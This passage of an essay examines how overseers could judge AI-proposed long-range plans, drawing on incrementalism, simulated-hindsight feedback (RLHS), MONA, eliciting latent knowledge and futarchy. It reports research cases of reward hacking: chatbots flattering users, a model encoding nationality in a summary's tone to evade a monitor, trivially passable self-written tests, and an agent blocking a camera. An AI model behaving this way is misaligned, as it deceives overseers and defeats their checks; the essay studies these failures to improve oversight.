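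Tarsney considers much larger stakes, comparing $1 million spent on cash for very poor people with the same sum spent on reducing the risk of human extinction. On deliberately cautious assumptions, the money lowers that risk over the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity stays on Earth, reducing extinction risk is the better use of the money only if k is below about 4 in 100 million a year. If humanity settles other stars at a steady speed, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and the limit on k rises to about 1.8 in 10,000. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the published version of the paper, uses a tougher short-term benchmark and lowers that limit to about 1.35 in 10,000.

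The result changes once Tarsney allows for uncertainty. Giving even small probabilities to a very stable and populous future makes the long-term option billions of times better in expectation. But that advantage may depend on tiny chances of enormous payoffs, and he is uneasy about basing decisions on them. A school committee rarely faces such stakes, so how quickly a reform's effects fade matters more to it.

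An action's effects can last even in an unpredictable world. The published paper describes a society whose moral values follow a random walk, improving or worsening by one step with equal probability in each period. A push that moves them up one step today raises their expected level by one step at every later date. After 30 periods, chance alone will typically have moved them about 5.5 steps up or down. A forecast of the state of those values would then be poor, but a forecast that the push's impact is one step would still be right on average. Someone looking back could hardly tell whether the push had helped.

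Tarsney also separates a lack of control, in which no available action would reliably improve the far future even for someone with perfect information, from a lack of knowledge, in which such actions exist but people cannot identify them. To illustrate the second, he imagines a book that gives key institutions exact instructions, along with new theorems and surprising but correct predictions that persuade them to obey. He finds a lack of knowledge somewhat more plausible. He says the distinction hardly matters for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for AI oversight. A more capable AI cannot do much better if the problem is a lack of control, but if the problem is a lack of knowledge, it might be able to write something like that book, which a committee could not tell from a persuasive fake.

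### When judging the foreseeable part is enough

Suppose the committee foresees an advantage of 2 units for the new plan, and the unforeseen effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10. The new plan then has only a 58% chance of being better. The committee should still choose it if it wants the highest expected value, because nothing it knows favours the old policy. It can make a reasonable choice without foreseeing everything, but it should expect to be wrong often.

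Complex cluelessness removes that assurance. If reasonable people could put the average size of the unforeseen effects anywhere from −5 to +5, the plan's expected advantage could lie anywhere from −3 to +7. The committee would then learn little about which option is better by judging the foreseeable part. Keeping the present policy would not avoid the problem, because these figures are for the difference between the two options.

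An AI's involvement gives a further reason to doubt symmetry, since the AI may foresee effects that the committee cannot, and could choose a plan because of them. If Barak and Edelman are right, it cannot do this for effects far in the future, which should be as random for the AI as for everyone else. But a search that rewards low early costs will still favour plans that defer costs, even if the AI foresees nothing beyond 2040. The committee can check for deferred repairs, new debts and pension promises without forecasting conditions in 2050.

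## The view that trial and correction make up for poor foresight

The committee could also try the school plan on a small scale and change course if the results are bad. Some political thinkers have long preferred this to judging a large plan in advance, because it takes much less foresight. The first of them were writing about governments, but some AI researchers now make a similar case for AI.

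### Small steps instead of a blueprint

The philosopher Karl Popper argued for this view in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and reality in society", which the blog post *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reproduces. He contrasted utopian engineers, who want to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineers, who reform one institution at a time to relieve some obvious evil. Popper argued that knowledge of facts comes from experience, and that nobody has enough experience of rebuilding societies to know what a blueprint will do. He thought that a failed reform of a single institution, such as one in education, does limited damage and is fairly easy to readjust.

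Small reforms are also easier to learn from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper thought changing many institutions at once makes it too hard to untangle causes and effects. He also feared that large plans silence criticism. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for years, so its planners have to ignore many complaints and will ignore justified ones too. Popper answered the objection that only large experiments are realistic by pointing out that governments try out new taxes and penal reforms without remaking everything else. Engineers can design a whole factory on paper, but only because they have learned from many small improvements to older ones.

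The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that most officials already work in small steps. In *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), he imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. The official could follow the textbook method, which means ranking every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, listing every possible policy, and working out which achieves the most. Lindblom believed this was workable only for very simple problems. In practice, officials pursue a few goals, compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and expect to revise their choice repeatedly. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later article on these ideas, adds that he relied on every important value having a watchdog who would object if officials neglected it. Working in small steps suits value-laden plans, because people who disagree about what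 schools are for may still agree on a small change. It works less well for people without a watchdog, such as pupils who are not yet born.

The economist Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a different reason to distrust central plans. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and is scattered among millions of people. Statistics cannot convey it to a central planner because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter locally. Hayek wanted to leave decisions that depend on this knowledge to the people on the spot, who can learn from prices what they need to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without knowing why.

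A capable AI could gather far more local knowledge than a planning board could in 1945. It might learn which families in each town rely on grandparents for childcare. But it could not collect knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how parents will respond to a lottery they have never faced. State schools also have no prices to signal a mistake, so the committee would need another source of feedback, such as a trial.

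### How a trial can beat a judgement in advance

The committee could first test a change in a randomised trial in a few schools, then expand, alter or drop it. It would make several smaller decisions, most of them based on earlier results, instead of a single judgement about thirty years. If the change is harmful, a trial in 1% of schools also does only about 1% as much damage as a national launch would over the same period.

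The main drawback of trial and correction is delay. Its effect can be measured with the earlier model of choosing between two plans, where r is again the correlation between the committee's estimates and the truth. Suppose the committee spends the first five of the thirty years on a small trial and keeps the present policy everywhere else. It then decides by combining its own estimate with the trial's result, and the errors in the two are independent. If the plan's benefits arrive evenly over the thirty years, the outcome depends on how closely the trial's result tracks the plan's full value.

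| Correlation of trial result with full value | Share of possible gain, judge with r = 0.2 | Share of possible gain, judge with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 20% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 76% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 76% |

A poor judge of long-run effects can almost triple its gain with an informative trial, but gets little from a trial whose early results are only weakly related to the later ones. A very good judge does worse if it waits for a trial. People who trusted an AI to see thirty years ahead would therefore consider a five-year trial a waste of time, while people who doubted its foresight or honesty would want one.

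A trial also reduces the disappointment that comes from picking the highest-scoring of a thousand plans, since the top score is likely to be too high. The trial result doesn't share that bias if nobody chose the plan for how it would do in the trial. This protection disappears if the AI knows what the trial will measure and searches for plans that do well on those measures.

### The case for treating AI this way

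The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They class AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades because people and organisations need time to change how they work. New knowledge about society will often require experiments on people, and they think societies probably will not, and should not, let such experiments expand quickly. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, a view close to Barak and Edelman's.

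Narayanan and Kapoor see little value in making a person approve every action an AI takes. They expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the system to lose out to a faster, less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic stops and actions that people can reverse. An AI would also have to earn larger responsibilities by doing well at smaller ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything important to do. For society as a whole, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody predicted.

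An AI might behave well in small jobs and badly once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it. Yudkowsky and others who expect AI to become far more capable than people doubt that any trial would catch such deception. If they are right, good results in a trial would be poor evidence of what the AI would do later.

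More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, took a position between two views they reject, one that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the other that existing institutions are fixed and technology will have to fit around them. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more for how fast society changes. They think slowing down can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo should not become a goal in itself. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs would still have to go through years of clinical trials, so they ask how regulators could make the trials faster. The school committee could likewise look for ways to get reliable results sooner.

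### When correction works

Correction works only if harm appears early, which it did not with leaded petrol, and if people can trace the harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that tracing is fairly easy when a vehicle fails, but that researchers still dispute which harms social media has caused.

Correction also requires that the change be reversible. A ministry can reinstate an entrance exam, but a child's wasted year is lost for good, and a closed university department would be hard to rebuild. The harm must also stay small while people are discovering it. Correction therefore cannot protect against the kind of disaster Yudkowsky fears, in which the first serious mistake kills everyone.

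Finally, someone must be able and willing to reverse the change. A minister who has staked a career on the lottery may explain away bad results. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that resilience needs many public bodies to act together, which the US government is not good at.

Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* (2024) argues that social policy rarely meets such conditions. Its example is American health care, where each reform created problems that led to further reforms, and the result is complicated and fragile. Feedback on such policies can be late, missing or misleading, and officials may have no incentive to act on it. This is good evidence that small steps do not guarantee improvement, but weaker evidence for a single grand redesign, which would risk much more and get the same poor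 feedback.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

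*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, other technologies had come to depend on the car, so changing it meant changing them too. The school plan could become entrenched in the same way. After twenty years, employers would recruit mainly from apprenticeships, universities would have closed departments, and few teachers would remember how to run the entrance exam.

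Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to choose options that are easy to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technologies available, making performance less sensitive to error and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. For schools, this might mean letting each city run its own lottery instead of building a single national system.

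Croy objects that this advice requires foresight too. Keeping a system correctable costs money, and nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution they had not foreseen. The money is wasted if the mistakes turn out to be trivial, and a less flexible option may be better if a problem is urgent. Croy concludes that people can usually predict some consequences, and that when they know very little they should pursue varied options, including some that are easy to correct.

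The objection is sound, but much of Collingridge's advice still holds, because it is often easier to judge whether a step is reversible than whether it is good. The committee may not know whether the country will need more historians in 2055, but it can still see that cutting a history department's budget for three years is easier to undo than closing the department.

### When an AI acts faster than results arrive

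An AI could make the dilemma worse by acting quickly. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note that once people automate a computational task, machines generally do it far faster and on a far greater scale than people can. But a school policy that begins with six-year-olds would still take just as long to show its effects at school-leaving age.

Suppose an AI revises the curriculum every month and each revision takes five years to affect exam results. It will have made sixty revisions before the first one affects them, and nobody will be able to tell which revision caused a fall in marks. Rapid expansion causes a similar problem. If a change starts in 1% of schools and the number of schools doubles every year, it will have reached 32% of schools when the first five-year results arrive. If the number doubles every three months, the change will reach every school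 in about twenty months, more than three years before those results.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. They also said the speed of adoption should be monitored, since regulators may otherwise act too late. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start does not show that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to change, so slow adoption does not protect against them.

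Defenders of trial and correction can still answer that people should slow such an AI down. The committee could let it propose revisions every month but adopt them only once a year, and could wait for results from one group of schools before adding the next. If some regions keep the entrance exam, the committee has a comparison and a working system to go back to. Some training methods also aim to limit how far ahead an AI plans.

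A school system can take these precautions because a few years' delay rarely causes a disaster. They are much harder to keep up when companies or armies are racing each other. If the AI runs the trial, someone else needs to choose the measures and collect the results.

### The school plan as a staged trial

The committee could divide its thirty years into four stages, and decide before each one which results would make it stop.

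| Stage | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Years 0–3: later start in 200 schools | Childcare problems, parents' complaints, early reading scores | Exam results at 16, careers |
| Years 3–8: lottery in five cities, more apprenticeships in three regions | Changes in tutoring and private schooling, drop-out among apprentices | How families treat a lottery they expect to last |
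| Years 8–18: all three changes in half the regions | How the changes interact, school-leavers' first jobs | Later careers, effects of national adoption |
| Years 18–30: everywhere except a few regions | Earnings of the first late starters up to age 37 | What the whole country would have been like without the plan |

Even the first stage could miss a small harm. Suppose the committee compares its 200 schools with 200 others, tests 60 pupils in each, and finds that 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools. The estimated effect has a margin of error of about 0.08 standard deviations. If starting later lowered scores by 0.05 standard deviations, the trial would miss it about three times in four. A larger trial would be more likely to detect the harm but would expose more children to it.

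The second stage would run into Lucas's problem. Parents who expect the lottery to end with the trial may keep paying for tutors in case the exam returns, just as firms respond differently to a temporary tax credit than to a permanent one. Others may move to a nearby city that still has the exam, which they could not do if every city used a lottery. The committee could reduce the first problem by guaranteeing the lottery for ten years, but it could not then end the lottery early if the results were bad.

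The third stage would show whether the three changes work together, which separate trials cannot show. But a country with a dozen regions would have only six in each group, so only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance. Electricians' wages would also be hard to interpret, because newly trained electricians could move to regions that had kept the old system.

When the committee decides on national adoption in year 18, the first children who started school late, at seven, will be 25. The committee will have to judge the rest of their working lives from exam results and first jobs, although some past programmes had effects in adulthood that early test scores did not predict.

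## Proposals for oversight that asks less of human foresight

Researchers have proposed several ways to rely less on foresight when an overseer must judge a plan before most of its results are in, as the committee must in year 18 of the staged trial. The overseer could look at simulated results instead of imagining them, reward an AI only for steps that make sense at the time, leave the verdict to people who will know more, or take forecasts from betting markets.

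### Judging simulated results

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Raters usually judge the answers right after the conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on these early ratings rewards a chatbot for raising expectations as well as for giving good advice.

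They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U be the total benefit a user gets from what happens afterwards, with later benefits counting for less. The foresight value is the average U under the user's beliefs when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the average U under a separate model of the world, which can predict U without reading the conversation. A chatbot can increase the foresight value by leading the user to a better decision or by making the user more hopeful about a bad one. It can increase the hindsight value only by improving the decision. For example, a shopper who needs an 8K television will be pleased to hear that a cheap set has 8K resolution, but not after learning that it doesn't.

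Liang and colleagues propose that raters score a chatbot's advice only after seeing a simulation of what the user would do with it and how that would turn out. They tested this by training small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, with a larger language model playing the user and the rater and simulating the outcomes. When the rater scored the advice before seeing any outcome, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell. In the shopping task, the average user ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. With simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and real value rose.

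Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about features and prices. They then decided whether to buy a product and rated the service. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest score was 1.

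| Measure | Trained on ratings before outcomes | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned how their purchases had turned out. For the chatbot trained on ordinary ratings, participants' first ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility. An overseer with only those first ratings could not have told which customers had received good advice or which chatbot was better.

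These were shopping choices with known answers. The researchers could look up the result of a purchase in a table of every product's features. No such table exists for a school plan, so someone would have to build a simulation of the country that was accurate thirty years ahead. The job of predicting the plan's effects would move from the committee to the simulator. Even if the committee interpreted the simulated results perfectly, its r, the correlation between its estimates and the truth, could be no higher than the simulator's. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive forms of simulation.

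They also argue that mistakes in the simulator give the chatbot no reason to mislead, because the mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user. This protects the committee from persuasion but not from the optimizer's curse, because an AI that submits the plan with the best simulated results will tend to pick one that the simulator overrates. For instance, a simulator built from data on families under the entrance exam might greatly underestimate how many would move house to get round a lottery.

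Simulation does have one advantage over waiting for real results. The committee could simulate the same country with and without the plan to estimate the plan's impact, whereas real results show only one of the two cases.

A simulator might also rank options well but misjudge how much they differ. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared a language model before and after training on simulated first interviews with psychiatric patients. In 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, training more than halved how often the model underestimated the urgency of a case. The improvement held when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the transcripts. The simulation had predicted the direction of the change in every clinical category, but not its size, and it could not identify the cases in which one model would do better than the other.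 This is encouraging for a committee that only wants to know which of two plans is better. It is less helpful for one that has to weigh a gain in wages against a loss in reading scores, because that committee needs to know the size of each. Psychiatrists could also check this simulation soon after it was built, whereas a thirty-year simulation would go unchecked for decades.

### Approving one step at a time

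*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that an AI's training depend on what an overseer expects from each action rather than on the action's later results.

Their concern is reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A hack can be a single action, such as flattering a user, but hacks that raise the reward only through several actions combined are harder to spot. Suppose an AI manages the school plan year by year and is rewarded for good exam results. In year 3 it might recommend a new exam board, and in year 8 it might ask that board for shorter papers that happen to be easier. The committee might see nothing wrong with either step.

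Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such combinations because it trains the AI to choose the action with the highest value of:

reward now + expected total of later rewards

Farquhar and colleagues replace the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval of the action

Approval here means the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) because the AI is trained to optimize only one step ahead, while the overseer tries to look further. In the example, the AI would get no credit in year 3 for the marks in year 8, so it would have no reason to recommend the exam board unless the committee thought the board a good idea for its own sake. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an AI trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while one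 trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the present state, the present reward and the approval.

They compared the two methods in three small tasks designed to encourage reward hacking. Both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In one task, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

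In another task, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model evaded the monitor that checked for nationality but still scored higher than the finances alone allowed, because it had learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances more sceptically. The MONA model made decisions about as good as the finances allowed, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

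The last task was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so that it could push both into the hole, while the fully short-sighted agent did not. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. This hurt performance, but even with large errors they could find a planning horizon long enough for the agent to complete the task and short enough to prevent it from obstructing the camera.

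MONA's safety depends on the overseer basing approval on their own expectations. In a further version of the loan task, the researchers instead let a fixed copy of the model finish each case and based approval on a score of its decision, and the hidden signals came back. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the kind that Liang and colleagues use. They would keep foresight feedback and use other methods against flattery, which MONA cannot prevent because it takes only one step. Each method therefore leaves a problem that the other is meant to fix. Simulated results make it harder to win approval with empty promises but can reward a hack that the overseer does not notice. MONA removes the reward for long schemes but still lets an AI gain by charming the overseer, so the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would still work on a committee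 that used MONA.

MONA is also little help to a committee that receives the whole school plan as one document, because writing the document is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. An AI following this advice would submit next year's budget and enrolment rules for approval, and propose the following year's later.

The main drawback is that the overseer's foresight limits how well the AI can do. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, and an AI trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it because no overseer would have approved. MONA can still produce better-than-human performance, since people can recognise some good actions that they would not have thought of. But the AI relies on the committee's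 estimates of long-run effects. In the earlier two-plan model, a committee with an r of 0.2 would get about 20% of the possible gain, even if the AI could have got 90% by itself.

MONA therefore requires less human foresight for safety than for success. A committee that cannot predict the long-run effects of a school policy will get an AI with no incentive to pursue hidden long-term schemes, but also a mediocre policy. Breaking the plan into yearly steps does not remove the problem, because the merit of next year's step still depends partly on what it leads to in thirty years. If Barak and Edelman are right that elaborate long-range strategies rarely work, MONA sacrifices little performance. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the AI systems of the time probably did not need MONA and recommended it mainly for future systems whose strategies people could not evaluate.

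They also describe a compromise that counts real rewards for a fixed number of steps and relies on approval for everything after that. The committee could let the AI learn from three years of actual results and judge later effects itself. A longer period generally makes the AI more capable but also gives it more room for schemes.

### Leaving the verdict to later people

The committee could also decline to judge the distant effects. People in the 2050s will know far more about whether the country has too few historians, so an AI might keep them safe and leave them free to decide.

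Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, outline such a scheme as part of a larger problem. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond by searching for actions after which it predicts a camera will show the diamond in place. Some of those actions would protect the diamond, and others would put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's predictions must somehow account for the picture, so the AI has the information, but people need a way to get an honest answer from it. With one, they could ask about anything they understood well, such as whether the diamond was still in the room or whether the people in a predicted future were alive and well.

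Honest answers of that kind would not settle whether a distant future was good, because judging it might take ideas nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a chain of judges. A person considers only the next 24 hours under each of the AI's possible actions and chooses whom, among the people in those possible futures, they would most trust to judge next. Usually this will be themselves a day later, fed, unharmed and a little better informed. That person chooses the next judge in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI predicts how the chain would go and takes the action the last judge would like best.

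The AI cannot predict in detail what someone at the far end would think, but Christiano and colleagues think it can manage with a cruder rule, which is to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and let them use these once they know what they want. For the school committee, this might mean improving teaching and saving money while keeping both the universities and the workshops open.

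Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans. People also have to accept a future in which AI does only the basics until they have made up their minds. The judges have to be reasonable too, since small errors at each handover could take the chain in a bad direction. Thirty years would involve almost 11,000 daily handovers. If each had one chance in 10,000 of going badly wrong, and nobody ever corrected a mistake, the chance of at least one such error would be about 67%. Christiano and colleagues reply that people without AI run the same risk, because everyone depends each day on the person they were the day before, and that nobody knows whether this process leads to a good outcome in either case.

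Manipulation is a harder problem for the scheme. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later that person decides, apparently freely, to devote their life to making paperclips. Inspecting each day in between would reveal nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible futures that looked equally good in advance. If the person comes to love paperclips only in the future with that advertisement, the AI should distrust the conclusion. But an unusual conclusion can also be the right one. If most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad, the few people who breathed normal air would look like the outliers. Christiano and colleagues would therefore exempt conditions close to those people are adapted to from this distrust.

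This problem is unavoidable with a school plan, because the plan would help form the people who later judge it. Adults who trained as electricians may think apprenticeships are obviously right, and those who sat the entrance exam may think the same of exams. Christiano and colleagues want a possible future to be evaluated by people from outside it, so that an AI gains nothing by making the people living in it easy to please. For a school plan, the AI would predict what people raised under the old system would think of life under the new one, though those people would not necessarily be impartial either.

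The central objection is that judging which plans keep options open itself requires a long-run forecast. Suppose a plan will turn out to be worth either +10 or −10, with equal probability, and a later committee will know which. If that committee is certain to be able to reverse a bad plan and undo its effects, adopting the plan now is worth 5 on average. If nobody will be able to reverse it, the average is 0. If the chance that reversal will still be possible is q, the average is 5q. The present committee no longer needs to predict whether the plan is good, but it has to predict q, which depends on how employers, universities and voters will have adapted to the plan by then. People can misjudge this badly, as Collingridge's example of the car shows.

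Christiano and colleagues offer a partial answer. If no AI can see far enough ahead to gain lasting influence, an AI that works for people loses nothing by concentrating on the near term. It needs long-range foresight only if it competes with a hostile AI that has such foresight, and it could then use the same reasoning as its rival. This argument applies to contests between AI systems, but it does not help a committee that has no opponent and can close off options simply by misjudging how hard a university department is to rebuild.

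As with Collingridge's advice to choose correctable options, q is probably still easier to judge than the plan's merit. But some choices cannot wait for better-informed judges. Children who are six now will start formal lessons this year or next, so keeping the present policy until someone knows more decides when they start.

A variant gives the judgement to AI systems instead of later people. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers whether people could defer to AIs that are trustworthy and wise enough to make their successors more so. According to the essay, people cannot effectively check how well an AI does this task, which makes it difficult to train an AI to do it properly. The committee would then have to judge the AI instead of the school plans, with equally little evidence about the distant results.

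### Letting markets make the forecasts

In the 1990s, before these AI proposals, the economist Robin Hanson worked on a way to divide the job of judging policies between voters and betting markets. His paper *Futarchy* proposes that people "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which officials would calculate after the fact. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and a proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would increase welfare.

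The market's estimate comes from bets that are called off if a condition is not met. For the school plan, one market would trade contracts that pay according to the country's welfare score in 2055 if the government adopts the plan, and return everyone's money if it does not. A second market would trade similar contracts that apply only if the government keeps the present policy. If the price is 62 in the first market and 58 in the second, the plan passes.

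Hanson argues that people who know little will stay out of such markets or lose their money, while anyone who sees an error in the price can profit by correcting it. He cites racetrack odds that beat experts' forecasts, orange juice prices that improved on official Florida weather forecasts, and betting markets that beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. These successes all involved state forecasts with short horizons. The school committee needs a long-range impact forecast, which the markets in Hanson's proposal may not provide.

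#### Conditional prices and causal effects

The price in a called-off market estimates how well the country will do *if* the government adopts the plan, but the committee wants to know how much better it will do *because* of the plan. Statisticians write the first as P(A|B), the probability of A given that B happens, and the second as P(A|do(B)), the probability of A if someone brings B about. The blog post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection to futarchy in 2015, and *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, made it better known. Dynomight compares the problem to research on vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, mostly because they are also richer, thinner and healthier. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D helps only a little, if at all.

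The school plan could mislead a market in the same way. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, giving a welfare score of 100 or 80 under the present policy, and the plan would lower the score by 2 either way. Governments prefer to launch reforms in good times, so the chance of adoption is 80% if the economy is strong and 20% if it is weak. The average score is then 94 if the government adopts the plan and 84 if it does not. Well-informed traders would set prices to match these averages, so the plan would appear to raise the score by 10 points even though it lowers it by 2.

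Dynomight argues that binding the government to follow the market would not solve this, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People bet on both coins, someone flips whichever has the higher price, and its contracts pay $1 for heads. Bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B if they expect to learn which way it lands before the market closes. Someone who buys a contract on B for 90 cents will make 10 cents if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back.

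A user of Manifold, a prediction site, tried this and arranged to reveal coin B's nature a day before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, traders quickly pushed coin B to about 90%. The article calls the example artificial, because real policies do not come with exact odds and a scheduled announcement of the truth. It also describes a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors in which conditional markets chose one side's moves and that side won 4–3. Random moves would win such a match half the time, so this is very weak evidence that the markets chose well.

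Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe, as long as low prices cancel the bets. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if a coin is flipped, but disagree about what would have happened if a cancelled flip had gone ahead. They would expect to earn the same from any contract, so they would bid the same even though their beliefs about the coin differ.

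In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in the coin examples. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes announcing the moment of decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If the right moment is uncertain, a market can include waiting as a third option each time. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he works through an example, designed as a worst case, in which a company's board should dismiss its chief executive but the market prices suggest keeping him. He finds that other assumptions seldom produce the wrong advice.

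This answer works well when prices reflect all the information that will influence the decision. With the school plan, ministers may know about a coming budget crisis that traders have only heard rumours of. The ministers could trade on that knowledge or publish it, but politicians often have reasons to do neither. Traders who thought others knew more would also treat the market's result as news about the economy.

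#### Choosing by lot

Random choice removes the bias more reliably. Hanson suggests that a government using his system could randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. This would do less harm than adopting changes at random. He says random rejection should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

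Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem as a question of how to score forecasts. The Brier score rewards honesty when every forecast will be scored. In a choice between policies, only the forecast for the chosen policy can be scored, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that simply choosing the option with the best forecast does not always reward honesty. For example, a forecaster who prefers one policy could predict disaster under the alternative and never be proved wrong, because the alternative is not tried. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues showing that a market whose prices guide a decision always gives traders a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

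The scoring then has to correct for each option's chance of being picked. If the committee would pick an option only 5% of the time, it multiplies the forecaster's score for that option by 20 when it does pick it, so that on average the forecaster earns what they would have earned if every option had been tried. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out the drawback that the decision maker must sometimes choose an option that the forecasts show to be worse. A country is very unlikely to draw lots over its whole school system. It could draw lots for a few towns, and the bets would then be about the plan's causal effect in those towns. But that is a randomised trial with betting added, and its long-run results would take as long to arrive as those of any other trial.

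The same difficulty arises if the committee replaces the traders with an AI forecaster. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers an AI whose stated confidence affects whether it may act without approval. Scoring its forecasts for accuracy does not guarantee honesty, because the AI also gains from being allowed to act. The paper cites a 2020 result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that when forecasts determine a decision, no incentive can ensure that a forecaster truthfully reports anything except the expected value of the action it recommends. A committee could therefore reward an AI for an honest estimate of how well its favoured school plan will do, but it could not rely on the AI's account of the plans it advised against. Because this limit comes from incentives, it would apply however accurately AI can forecast.

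#### Bets that take thirty years

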